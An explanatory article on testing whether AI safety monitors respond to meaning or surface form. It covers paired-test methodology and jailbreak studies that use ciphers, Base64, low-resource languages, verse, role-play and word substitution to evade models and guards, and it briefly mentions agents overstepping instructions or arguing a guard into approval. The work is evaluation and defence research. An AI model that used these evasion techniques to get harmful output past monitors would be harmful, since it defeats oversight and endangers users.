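# Do output monitors track meaning or surface form when harmful text changes style, language or encoding?

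## What is an output monitor, and what would it mean for it to track meaning?

An output monitor is an automatic system that reads what an AI system writes or does and assesses whether that output is safe. Companies use monitors to stop a chatbot's harmful answer before or while a user reads it. They also use them to stop AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, from running damaging commands. Researchers use monitors to count a model's harmful answers in an experiment.

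Most monitors are language models or smaller classifiers that learned their task from examples in particular words, languages and styles. A monitor can therefore learn what harmful content means or what it usually looks like. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary test data, and the difference shows only when someone expresses the same content in an unusual way.

### The parts of a monitored system

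The first defence is the answering model, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is not reliable, and in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) gives this as the reason for adding separate monitors. Refusals and monitor verdicts are easy to confuse when reading results. An experiment which finds that a model answers a harmful question put in verse measures the model's refusals, and a monitor might still have caught the answer.

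A filter's blocks can also be mistaken for the model's own refusals. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model alone refused 3 of them. With the Jev filter added, the system refused 27. The filter accounted for 24 of those, but a user would have noticed only that the chatbot refused more often.

An input monitor reads the request before the answering model does. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that returns a safe or unsafe verdict with scores for categories of harm, and leaves the surrounding application to act on them. Blocking a request at this point also saves the computation needed to generate an answer. But an innocent request can still lead to a harmful answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several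 paragraphs.

Their own system is an output monitor. It assigns a probability of harm to every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, so that an application can stop an answer midway. The label applies to the answer, with the prompt used only as context. If someone asks for arson techniques and the answer explains how investigators examine fires, the answer is safe. An answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the procedure is unsafe. Seeing the answer can also correct a mistaken verdict. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that the same guard may pass a prompt on its own but flag it once the response is attached.

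Some monitors judge the whole exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains why the company moved to this design. Its earlier system judged requests and answers separately, and testers found that a model could use innocuous words in place of the names of dangerous chemicals. Such an answer looks harmless unless the monitor also sees the question that set up the code. A classifier for the whole exchange cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, but it used 50% more compute. Anthropic therefore screens all traffic first with a probe, a simple classifier that is trained on the model's internal activations and needs little compute. Only the exchanges that the probe finds suspicious go on to the larger classifier. HaloGuard 2.0, an ordinary output monitor, also receives the prompt, so the boundary between the two types is not sharp.

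Monitors for agents often have to judge actions. A step-level guard decides whether each tool call (a command that the agent sends to a program, file system or website) is safe before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has such a guard, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would use it by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the guard receives only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot argue the guard into approval, and tool outputs, which can contain hostile instructions. It instructs the guard to weigh a command's real-world impact over its "surface text". For example, if the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the guard should judge the script. A guard for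 shell commands therefore faces the same problem of form and meaning as a monitor for sentences.

Monitors built for chat do not transfer well to checking an agent's actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) observes that when Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, judges a command to erase an entire file system, its verdict depends on the surrounding text, even though what matters is that the deletion cannot be undone. *StepGuard* (2026) reports a guard that got better at judging complete records of an agent's actions but worse at judging single steps, so skill at judging whole records does not guarantee skill at judging steps. Speed also matters, because the agent has to wait for each check. In a comparison in *ToolSafe* (2026), one check by AGrail, a guard that is itself an agent and works through a checklist, took about eight times as long as one by a guard model.

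A guard model is one trained specifically to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. WildGuard, one of the most widely tested, detects harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals (*ExpGuard*, 2026). A safety judge labels responses, usually to score a benchmark, and a general chat model with a grading prompt can serve as one. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) call such judges the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. A judge that reacts to surface form can therefore distort published findings about other models, including how they react to surface form.

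### Surface form and the ways to change it

The surface form of a text is the words, characters, language, genre and layout used to express its content. A meaning-preserving transformation changes the surface form but not the harmful content, so the correct verdict stays the same. The table sorts these transformations by what a reader has to do to recover the content, using the harmless sentence "The shop closes at nine."

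| What the reader must do | Typical changes | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read past a new register | Rewording, a different tone, verse | "Patrons are advised that the premises shut at nine." |
| Translate | Another language, or a mixture | "Le magasin ferme à neuf heures." |
| See through a fictional frame | Role-play, stories, hypothetical cases | A character in a story tells another when the real shop closes. |
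| Reassemble fragments | Splitting across messages or parts of a document | "The shop closes" in one message, "at nine" in a later one |
| Decode | Ciphers, encodings, altered characters | "enin ta sesolc pohs ehT" |

Real cases often combine several of these changes, as a poem in a foreign language does. Catalogues of jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to answer what it should refuse) tend to group them by the trick involved. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into seven families. It puts fictional scenarios, splitting and encoding in separate families, and rewording in the same family as encoding. Some families, such as persuasion and false claims of authority, put pressure on the answering model and need not disguise the content.

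For monitors, it is more useful to sort changes to a text by how much work a reader must do to recover the meaning, because this helps explain why a monitor fails. If a monitor misses a text in cipher, it may be unable to decode it. Missing the same content in a polite paraphrase needs another explanation, because the paraphrase is in plain language.

Changing the style, language or encoding of a text can also change its meaning, so each change needs to be checked. Disguising an answer can lower its quality. Anthropic found that some jailbreak methods lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. An answer produced this way may be less dangerous because it is worse, in which case a monitor would be right to rate it as less harmful.

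### Two requirements

A monitor tracks meaning if its verdict stays the same when only the form of a text changes, and if its verdict changes when the meaning changes from harmful to harmless or back. Write M(x) for the monitor's verdict on a text x. Then

- M(T(x)) = M(x) for every meaning-preserving transformation T;
- M(x′) ≠ M(x) whenever x′ differs from x in a way that changes the correct verdict.

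(A monitor with its two labels swapped would pass both, so it must also get some plain cases right.)

Giving the same verdict when a text's form changes is not enough to show that a monitor tracks meaning. A monitor that flags everything, or one that flags nothing, would also give the same verdict after the text was translated or encoded.

The same pair of demands appeared earlier in research on image recognition. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that neural networks are too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task and too insensitive to many that do. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that fixing one fault can worsen the other. Developers had trained classifiers of handwritten digits to ignore any sufficiently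 small change to the pixels. But changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, and a classifier with too much of this training still labels it a 3. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images after any change within a set size. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that size, it agreed with human labellers 12% of the time.

It is hard to define a "small" change. The number of changed pixels is a poor guide to whether a digit has become a different digit, and Tramèr and colleagues proved that no easy substitute exists. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their experiments used images, but the argument applies to any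 kind of input. For text, it suggests that no simple rule, such as counting changed words, can certify that a rewording keeps the harmful meaning, so somebody has to read both versions and judge.

Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard, an output monitor, on 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt, an answer that turns harmful partway through and a safe answer. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer. They concluded that the guard was basing its decisions on the prompt, which both answers shared. Such a guard could look very steady in a test that only reworded the answers, because the prompt would stay the same.

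Relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without adding matched harmful ones, halved the guard's false alarms. But the guard also caught 17 percentage points less of the harmful material, because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

### Recall and false positive rate

Recall is the share of harmful items that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Some papers report the false negative rate instead, which is 100% minus recall.

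Take an invented monitor that flags 90 of 100 harmful texts in plain prose. Someone puts the same 100 texts into verse, keeping the content, and now it flags 60. Recall has fallen from 90% to 60%. The verdict has changed on at least 30 texts and possibly on as many as 50, if the monitor lost 40 that it had caught in prose and picked up the 10 that it had missed. (That share is the flip rate, and it needs comparing with the noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change when the input is merely repeated or trivially altered.)

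The 60% detection rate on harmful poems is informative only alongside the rate at which the monitor flags harmless ones. If it flags 2% of harmless poems, it still separates harmful verse from harmless verse but misses more of the harmful text. If it flags 55%, its verdicts on poetry are close to chance. A monitor that flags 95% of both harmful and harmless poems has high recall, but it is in effect detecting poetry rather than harm.

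Operators can usually raise a monitor's recall by accepting more false positives. Many monitors score text and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. To compare monitors fairly, Karne set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts before measuring recall.

A monitor's recall and false positive rate mean little unless they are reported together, because improving one can worsen the other. Anthropic's step-level guard has two stages. A fast filter wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A slower check of whatever the filter flagged lowers wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. At the permissive extreme, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found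 versions of Llama Guard that passed 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

### When the meaning itself is in dispute

All this assumes that we can tell when two texts mean the same thing, and for much harmful content we can. A working recipe for a poison keeps its meaning, and stays dangerous, when it is translated or recited by a villain in a novel. Other content, such as a threat, an insult or incitement, does harm through what the speaker is doing by saying it. When one character in a play threatens another, nobody in the audience is threatened, so the fictional frame changes the threat's meaning.

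The distinction philosophers of language draw between using words and mentioning them describes part of the difficulty. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of statements in which one person makes a hateful or false claim and another repeats part of it to rebut it. The longest phrase the two statements shared averaged about three and a half words, yet the correct verdicts are opposite. GPT-4, the most accurate model tested, still labelled about 9% of the rebuttals of hate speech as hateful. A monitor that ignored the framing and responded only to the repeated phrase would make this mistake.

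The right verdict also depends on the setting. *Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of material that is appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental health support platform. Alloula and colleagues therefore split a verdict into two steps. The judge identifies the kind and severity of sensitive content in a text, then applies a policy to decide whether the text is safe or unsafe. The first step can give the same result for a newsroom's writing tool and a general chatbot while the second gives different verdicts, because accurate journalism has to describe violence. The verdict on the same content can therefore legitimately change with the policy, but not with the wording.

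That helps less with satire or fiction, where the genre affects what the content is. Even careful readers disagree about these cases. The annotators in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) needed context to judge some statements. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) attributes some disagreements over labels to policies that don't specify how to treat requests set in hypothetical scenarios. A monitor's confidence may not show which cases are contested. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a monitor can be more confident where people disagree more, which would hide the satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language that most need a person's judgement.

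None of these doubts arise when a recipe is encoded, because the decoded text is identical to the original, but all of them arise when a political insult is put into a comic monologue. A test that counted every changed verdict on the monologue as a failure would mark the monitor wrong on a question that people disagree about.

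## How can a test tell whether a monitor responds to meaning or to form?

The standard method is a paired experiment, in which researchers give a monitor the same content in two forms and count how often its verdict changes. It is hard to make sure that only the form has changed, and that the verdict would not have changed even if the form had stayed the same.

### From HateCheck to paired tests

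The idea comes from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to programs that process language, in a framework called CheckList. An invariance test changes a text in a way that should not affect the program's answer. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a program rates the tweet as positive or negative. Yet changing place names altered the answers of Google's commercial model in 20.8% of cases. A directional test makes a change, such as adding an insult, that should move the answer in a known direction. The two tests correspond to the two requirements for tracking meaning.

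*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) built on this framework to test hate speech classifiers. The researchers interviewed 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 groups of short test sentences. Eighteen groups express hate in different ways, including misspellings and spaces between the letters of a word. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". Five people labelled every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers discarded the sentence and all others made from the same template, which left 3,728. They also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Disputed cases such as the comic monologue therefore don't count as errors, but HateCheck also doesn't test how classifiers handle them.

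Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, correctly labelled 89.5% of the hateful sentences but only 3.8% of the harmless ones that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". A test with only hateful sentences would have made it look reliable. Even with a full set of tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it shows only that a particular weakness did not appear on the sentences tried.

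HateCheck reports accuracy for each group of sentences. Perspective correctly classified 98.6% of the plainest expressions of hatred and 74.0% of hateful sentences with spaces inside words. But the two groups contain different sentences, so differences in content may explain part of the gap. The paired tests of 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem by comparing each text with an altered version of itself. They also use longer material, such as full chatbot answers and records of agents' actions, while HateCheck's sentences average nine words. Many current monitors are language models whose verdicts can vary from run to run, so the more careful of these tests also measure that variation.

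### The experiment step by step

1. Collect texts with known correct verdicts, some harmful and some harmless.
2. Apply one transformation to all of them, for example translation into Turkish.
3. Check that the correct verdict still holds for each new version, and repair or discard those for which it does not.
4. Run the monitor on both versions with the same settings and the same threshold.
5. Count the changed verdicts, keeping harmful and harmless texts apart and noting the direction of each change.

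It is best to finish the third step before starting the fourth, because a researcher who can still edit the texts after seeing the monitor's verdicts may end up keeping the versions that fool it.

With M and T as before, and P for a trivial change such as an extra space, the main quantities are:

- flip rate: F(T) = (number of texts for which M(T(x)) ≠ M(x)) / (number of texts);
- flip rate minus the noise floor: F(T) − F(P);
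- change in recall: ΔRecall = recall on the transformed harmful texts − recall on the originals;
- change in false positive rate: ΔFPR = false positive rate on the transformed harmless texts − the rate on the originals.

The flip rate can differ widely from the change in recall, because new catches offset new misses in recall but not in the flip rate. Suppose that, after n harmful texts change form, the monitor misses b that it had caught and catches c that it had missed. The flip rate on these texts is (b + c)/n, while recall changes by (c − b)/n.

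In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested step-level guards on 1,220 recorded agent actions, translating only the user's request. One guard, TS-Guard, changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish, but it also changed 4.5% when the researchers changed only the spacing. The Turkish can therefore account for the remaining 4.8 percentage points.

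The guard's verdict changed on about 113 actions with the Turkish request and on about 55 with the new spacing. The difference, about 58, estimates the size of the language effect, but it doesn't show which of the 113 changes were due to language, since some verdicts close to the guard's threshold might have changed anyway.

With the Turkish requests, TS-Guard's false positive rate rose by 2.8 percentage points and its recall fell by 3.1. The set contains 868 safe actions and 352 unsafe ones, so the guard wrongly blocked a net total of about 24 more safe actions and missed about 11 more unsafe ones. Thirty-five changed verdicts would have been enough to cause this, and the other 78 or so cancelled each other out. The flip rate therefore reveals instability that the error rates mostly miss, but on its own it exaggerates the guard's loss of accuracy.

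Published flip rates also differ in what they count. Demirkiran and Ernstberger count changes among all verdicts. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which tested safety judges by placing fixed sentences around chatbot answers, counts changes only among verdicts that were right at first. If the invented monitor from the previous section stopped catching 40 of the 90 harmful texts it had caught in prose and started catching the 10 it had missed, its flip rate would be 50% by the first definition and 44% by the second. The second definition also leaves out changes that make a judge stricter on harmful texts. Adding a disclaimer led Claude, one of the judges, to catch 10 harmful answers it had previously missed, but its flip rate was still zero.

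*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) uses several paraphrases of each answer and counts the answer as flipped if any of them changes the verdict. This produces much higher figures than counting each paraphrase separately. If a guard changed its verdict at random on 3% of paraphrases, 26% of answers with ten paraphrases would count as flipped.

### The McNemar test

Even a real difference in flip counts may be luck. The McNemar test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. Here are invented counts for 200 harmful texts before and after a transformation:

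| | Flagged after | Not flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged before** | 150 | 18 |
| **Not flagged before** | 6 | 26 |

Recall fell from 168 out of 200 (84%) to 156 (78%). The test uses only the 24 texts whose verdict changed, because the other 176 give no information about the direction of change. Of the 24, 18 went from flagged to missed and 6 from missed to flagged. If the transformation had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, would be about 2.3%. The fall in recall is therefore statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

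If the 24 changes had split 13 to 11, the flip rate would still be 12%, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 84% of the time. The monitor would change its verdicts just as often, with no clear shift toward leniency. A non-significant McNemar result therefore does not show that a monitor ignores form, and it should be reported with the flip rate.

(With many changed pairs, researchers often use an approximation, χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), in place of the coin-toss calculation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, switches to it at 25.)

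The test has little power when few verdicts change. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how answering models react to reworded requests. In their typical comparison, the verdict changed in 26 of 370 pairs. They calculated that with so few changes, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if at least about 78% of the changes go in the same direction. Running many tests also raises the risk of false positives. Twenty comparisons will produce about one "significant" result by luck alone, so they also applied a stricter standard to the whole set.

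The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is often false. The 1,220 actions in the Turkish test come from only 58 user requests. On the 26 actions from one request, a question about hotels in Paris, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% to blocking 92%. That is about 21 changed verdicts, nearly a fifth of the total, from a single translated sentence. Demirkiran and Ernstberger partly allowed for this by resampling whole records of agent activity instead of single actions. But the 589 records come from only 58 requests, and the researchers acknowledge that their margins of error are probably still too narrow.

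### Controls and the errors they prevent

Repeated runs help a researcher distinguish a monitor's randomness from a response to form. In the same study, the open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed. Six kinds of English rewording changed between 12.4% and 14.9% of verdicts. Because the spacing change produced a similar rate, the rewording results don't show that about one verdict in eight depended on the wording.

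Rerunning identical text is not always enough to measure a monitor's noise. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran TS-Guard in a mode that always picks the most probable next word, which removes deliberate randomness, but its verdicts still shifted with the spacing. Zhou, Ye and colleagues scored each original answer three times and counted how often the three verdicts were not all the same. If runs are independent, three verdicts will disagree one and a half times as often as two. Noise floors, like flip rates, are therefore not interchangeable between studies.

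Encoded text needs further controls, because encoding a request usually changes several things at once. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The models saw the requests in plain English and under 19 kinds of alteration.

Testing a guard on the harmless set in the same encoding shows whether it flags anything in cipher, regardless of meaning. The test also needs the harmless set in plain English, because the two guards' false positive rates already differed by 22 percentage points before any encoding. Someone comparing only encoded requests could wrongly attribute that difference to the encoding.

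An encoded request also tends to come with a wrapper, a few words announcing that it is encoded, and a guard may react to those words. To separate the wrapper's effect from that of the encoding, Zhang and colleagues put plain text inside the same wrapper. When the letters of 100 harmful requests were altered with extra marks similar to accents, WildGuard flagged 25 of the requests. But it flagged 44 of 100 harmless requests in plain English inside the wrapper, so the 25 are not evidence that it recognised the harm. The wrapper does not explain the 44, since WildGuard flagged 45 of the harmless requests without it. Across the alterations that passed the study's other checks, the wrapper made little difference to either guard.

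Length is a less obvious source of error. In the standard test sets, harmful and harmless requests differ in length, and longer requests generally remain longer after encoding, so a classifier could use length to separate encoded requests fairly well without understanding them. The usual check for luck is to shuffle the labels many times and see how well the classifier scores against the shuffled labels. Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among texts of similar length, so that length alone would help as much with the shuffled labels as with the real ones. They applied this check to probes for harmful content in the guards' internal activations. With ordinary shuffling, the probes seemed to detect harmful content under 17 of the 19 alterations in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. With matched lengths, the numbers fell to 6 and 7.

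For the guards' verdicts, they needed a different comparison. Each guard had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones better than a rule that used only length and flagged the same number of texts. They measured length in tokens as well as characters, because some encodings break a text into many more tokens without making it look longer.

### Three ways to keep the meaning fixed

All these figures depend on the third step of the experiment, which checks that the correct verdict has not changed. For a reversible cipher, a program can decode the text and compare it with the original. Rewording and translation can't be checked this way, so researchers have to rely on judgement.

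The most flexible method is to have a language model rewrite each text, then filter out versions that changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, for both steps. They tested it as a filter on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had already rated for similarity. When it accepted a pair as equivalent, it was right 64% of the time. Accepting only its most confident answers raised its accuracy on accepted pairs to 92%, but it then found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. The filter probably did better on actual paraphrases, since only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. Still, some doubtful paraphrases got through, such as "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 for the first to 0.90 for the second. That change may well be correct, because a demand to keep everyone out is harsher than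 a demand to keep out people without permission.

Harmful texts are also difficult to rewrite because, as Zhou, Yao and colleagues point out, models trained to be safe refuse to rewrite them or distort them. If the rewriter softens a text and a monitor then correctly passes it, the experiment wrongly counts a mistake. If the rewriter refuses the worst texts, the sample loses the cases that matter most. Zhou, Yao and colleagues therefore made most of their rewrites with machine translation, which does not refuse, and produced English paraphrases by translating sentences into another language and back. They also recalculated their results using only the versions that a separate model rated as keeping the original intent, and found almost no change. Any study that relies on rewriting could run the same check.

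Researchers can also check a translation through back-translation, which means translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. Nobody on Demirkiran and Ernstberger's team reads Amharic, and this check led them to repair four of their 58 Amharic requests. In one, "highest-rated" had become "highly rated", and in another "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner". The check can raise false alarms, as it did when "Sarah" came back as "Sara". It can also miss losses of tone, because an insult that sounds mild in the new language may return to English at full strength. Some content has no equivalent in the new language, so there is no translation to check. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends HateCheck to ten languages, leaves out slurs that their targets have reclaimed, because most of the languages have no direct counterpart.

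The safest way to keep a text's meaning constant is to leave the text unchanged and vary only what surrounds it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the user's request but kept the agent's actions, which the guards had to judge, byte-for-byte identical. Zhou, Ye and colleagues left chatbot answers unchanged and varied only what came before or after them. This avoids rewriting errors in the judged text, but added words may carry meaning of their own. For example, a preface saying that the material belongs to a university course makes a factual claim that a judge should arguably take into account. Zhou, Ye and colleagues therefore reported such additions separately from those that changed only the tone.

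Two people also checked a sample of 145 items, although one was an author and the other saw only 40. They found the content unchanged in every item they checked, and confirmed that 90 of 100 changed verdicts were the judge's errors. The other ten came from answers the original benchmark had mislabelled.

Translating the request but not the judged text also limits the experiment to showing how a guard reacts to the language around an action, so a guard that ignored the request would pass perfectly. Testing how well a monitor recognises harmful content written in Turkish requires translating the content itself, which risks introducing errors.

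## What do jailbreak studies with ciphers, languages, poetry and role-play show about monitors?

Most jailbreak studies test the answering model alone. Researchers send it harmful requests in an unusual form and report the attack success rate, which is the share of those requests that get a harmful answer. This rate measures the model's refusals, not whether a monitor would flag its answers.

How much a jailbreak result suggests about a monitor depends on what the monitor reads. An input monitor reads the same disguised request as the model, so it may fail for the same reason. An output monitor reads the answer, which may no longer be disguised, because models often answer a request in verse with ordinary prose.

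### Ciphers and role-play in 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an explanation of why jailbreaks work that later studies still use. A language model first learns from a huge and varied body of text, and its developers then train it to refuse harmful requests using a much narrower set of examples. The model may therefore learn to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without ever being trained to refuse harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization, meaning that the model's abilities extend to forms of text that its safety training did not cover. They distinguish it from competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Role-play prompts mainly exploit competing objectives.

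The researchers labelled the answers to 32 harmful requests by hand. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the requests in plain English and 34% in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3% of the Base64 requests because it could not read them, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to label.

A role-play prompt that was popular online at the time jailbroke GPT-4 on 75% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on none. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same role-play. It had probably learned to refuse that kind of role-play whatever the request, so its refusals are not evidence that it recognised the harm.

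Wei and colleagues argued that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request or answer written in it. They based this argument on their results with answering models and did not test any filters. Their data also suggest that being able to read an encoding is not enough, because GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and still answered a third of them. This ability is not strictly necessary either, since a weak filter could block everything it cannot read, although it would then block harmless encoded text too.

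Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, extended the idea to whole conversations in cipher with a test called CipherChat. With the most effective English cipher, an average of 72.1% of GPT-4's answers across 11 topics were unsafe, compared with 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Part of that difference again reflects the models' ability. Human checkers who read 50 replies from each model in this cipher found all of GPT-4's natural and relevant, but only 48% of GPT-3.5's.

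However, CipherChat's prompts also gave the model a role and showed it examples of unsafe answers. When the researchers kept a similar setup but encoded nothing, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of questions about crime, compared with 55% to 73% for the real ciphers. With the unsafe examples alone, the rate was 1.0%. Yuan and colleagues suggested that models have a "secret cipher" of their own. A simpler explanation is that the setup was enough to make GPT-4 answer, without the encoding. In the version without a cipher, the harmful question was in plain English, so any ordinary input monitor could have read it.

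### Low-resource languages in 2023

Two studies published in October 2023 found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, then labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with about 1% of the requests in English. For 79% of the requests, it complied in at least one of four low-resource languages. The rates for each of these languages ranged from 16% to 53%. If the four attempts were independent, at least one would succeed for about 84% of requests, so much of the 79% figure comes from having four attempts.

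In two of the four languages, about two thirds of the replies were unclear. Some showed that GPT-4 had misunderstood the request, for example by mistaking a computer "script" for the script of a play. So when GPT-4 didn't give a harmful answer in these languages, it was often because it hadn't understood the request.

For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages to create the MultiJail dataset. In low-resource languages, the same version of GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of the prompts and ChatGPT to 14.9%. In English, both rates were below 1%. The low-resource rates are well below those of Yong and colleagues, but the two studies used different prompts, mostly different languages and different translators, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the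 gap.

Neither study ran a monitor, but both translated the answers back into English before anyone judged them, and the judges could still recognise the harmful ones. A monitor that translated the answers first would have had the same text.

### Verse and literary styles

The highest recent attack success rates come from two studies with several authors in common. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time to 20 hand-written poems, each containing a harmful request. The study reports no rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so the effect of the verse is unclear from this figure. In a larger experiment, which did include a prose baseline, a language model turned 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark into verse, and the attack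 success rate rose from 8.08% to 43.07%.

The increase in unsafe answers varied by developer, from 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 62 for DeepSeek's. One of the 25 models gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. The weakness is therefore common, but "universal" in the title is an overstatement.

Bisconti and colleagues also did not separate the effects of metre, metaphor and storytelling, so it is unclear which features made the poems work. They acknowledge that turning a request into verse shifts its meaning a little. They discarded poems that no longer belonged to the original category of harm (fewer than 1%), but a request can stay in its category and still become vaguer or ask for something slightly different. They also note that they did not test downstream filters, which might weaken or strengthen the effect.

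Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, extended the approach to five literary and scholarly styles and 31 models. The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the original prompts and about 55% of the rewritten ones. For rewritten prompts, the average rate was between 37% and 65% for each style and between 9% and 81% for each model. The researchers conclude that refusals remain "too dependent on surface form".

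The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the rewritten prompts change the style and also give the model a new task, such as interpreting a text. Completing that task produces the harmful answer. Galisai and colleagues designed the benchmark this way to exploit competing objectives as well as mismatched generalization. Some of the increase may therefore come from the model's tendency to complete assigned tasks, but the benchmark cannot show how much. Measuring this would require two more versions of each prompt, one that adds the task but keeps the plain wording and one that changes the style without adding a task.

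If the unfamiliar style hides the harmful request from the model, an input monitor may miss the request too. But if the model answers because of the added task, a monitor that only classifies text might be unaffected.

The rates themselves are also somewhat uncertain, because both studies used language models to label the answers. Three models voted on each answer, and all three were also among the models being tested. In the humanities benchmark, the judges saw the answer but not the request, and were instructed to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. The same rule applied to answers to the original prompts, but it could have raised the rate for rewritten prompts more, because a long commentary on an obscure text is harder to judge than a flat refusal. Safety judges also have other weaknesses, including some that depend on an answer's tone and layout.

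*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that existing methods are often inadequate for deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded, and that a judge should assess whether the answer is accurate and substantial as well as whether it looks harmful. Some of the reported successes might not meet that standard. But judging errors could explain the whole gap in the humanities benchmark only if the judges were wrong about roughly half of the answers to rewritten prompts. In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues collected 2,100 human labels for 600 answers and report strong agreement between those labels and a similar panel of judges. The increase in successful jailbreaks is very probably real, though its size is uncertain.

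### Stable averages and unstable answers

Zhou, Yao and colleagues used stricter controls in their August 2026 study of reworded requests and found much smaller average effects. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect or hypothetical question. No form was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and five of those showed fewer unsafe answers. The sixth was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where the rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.6% to 13.5%.

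The averages don't show how many requests were handled safely in the original wording but received an unsafe answer in at least one other form, which was between 5% and 13% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example. It answered 14.9% of the requests unsafely in the original wording and a smaller share in each of the other forms, yet another 13.0% received an unsafe answer in at least one of those forms. Testing only the original wording would have found about half of the requests that it could answer unsafely.

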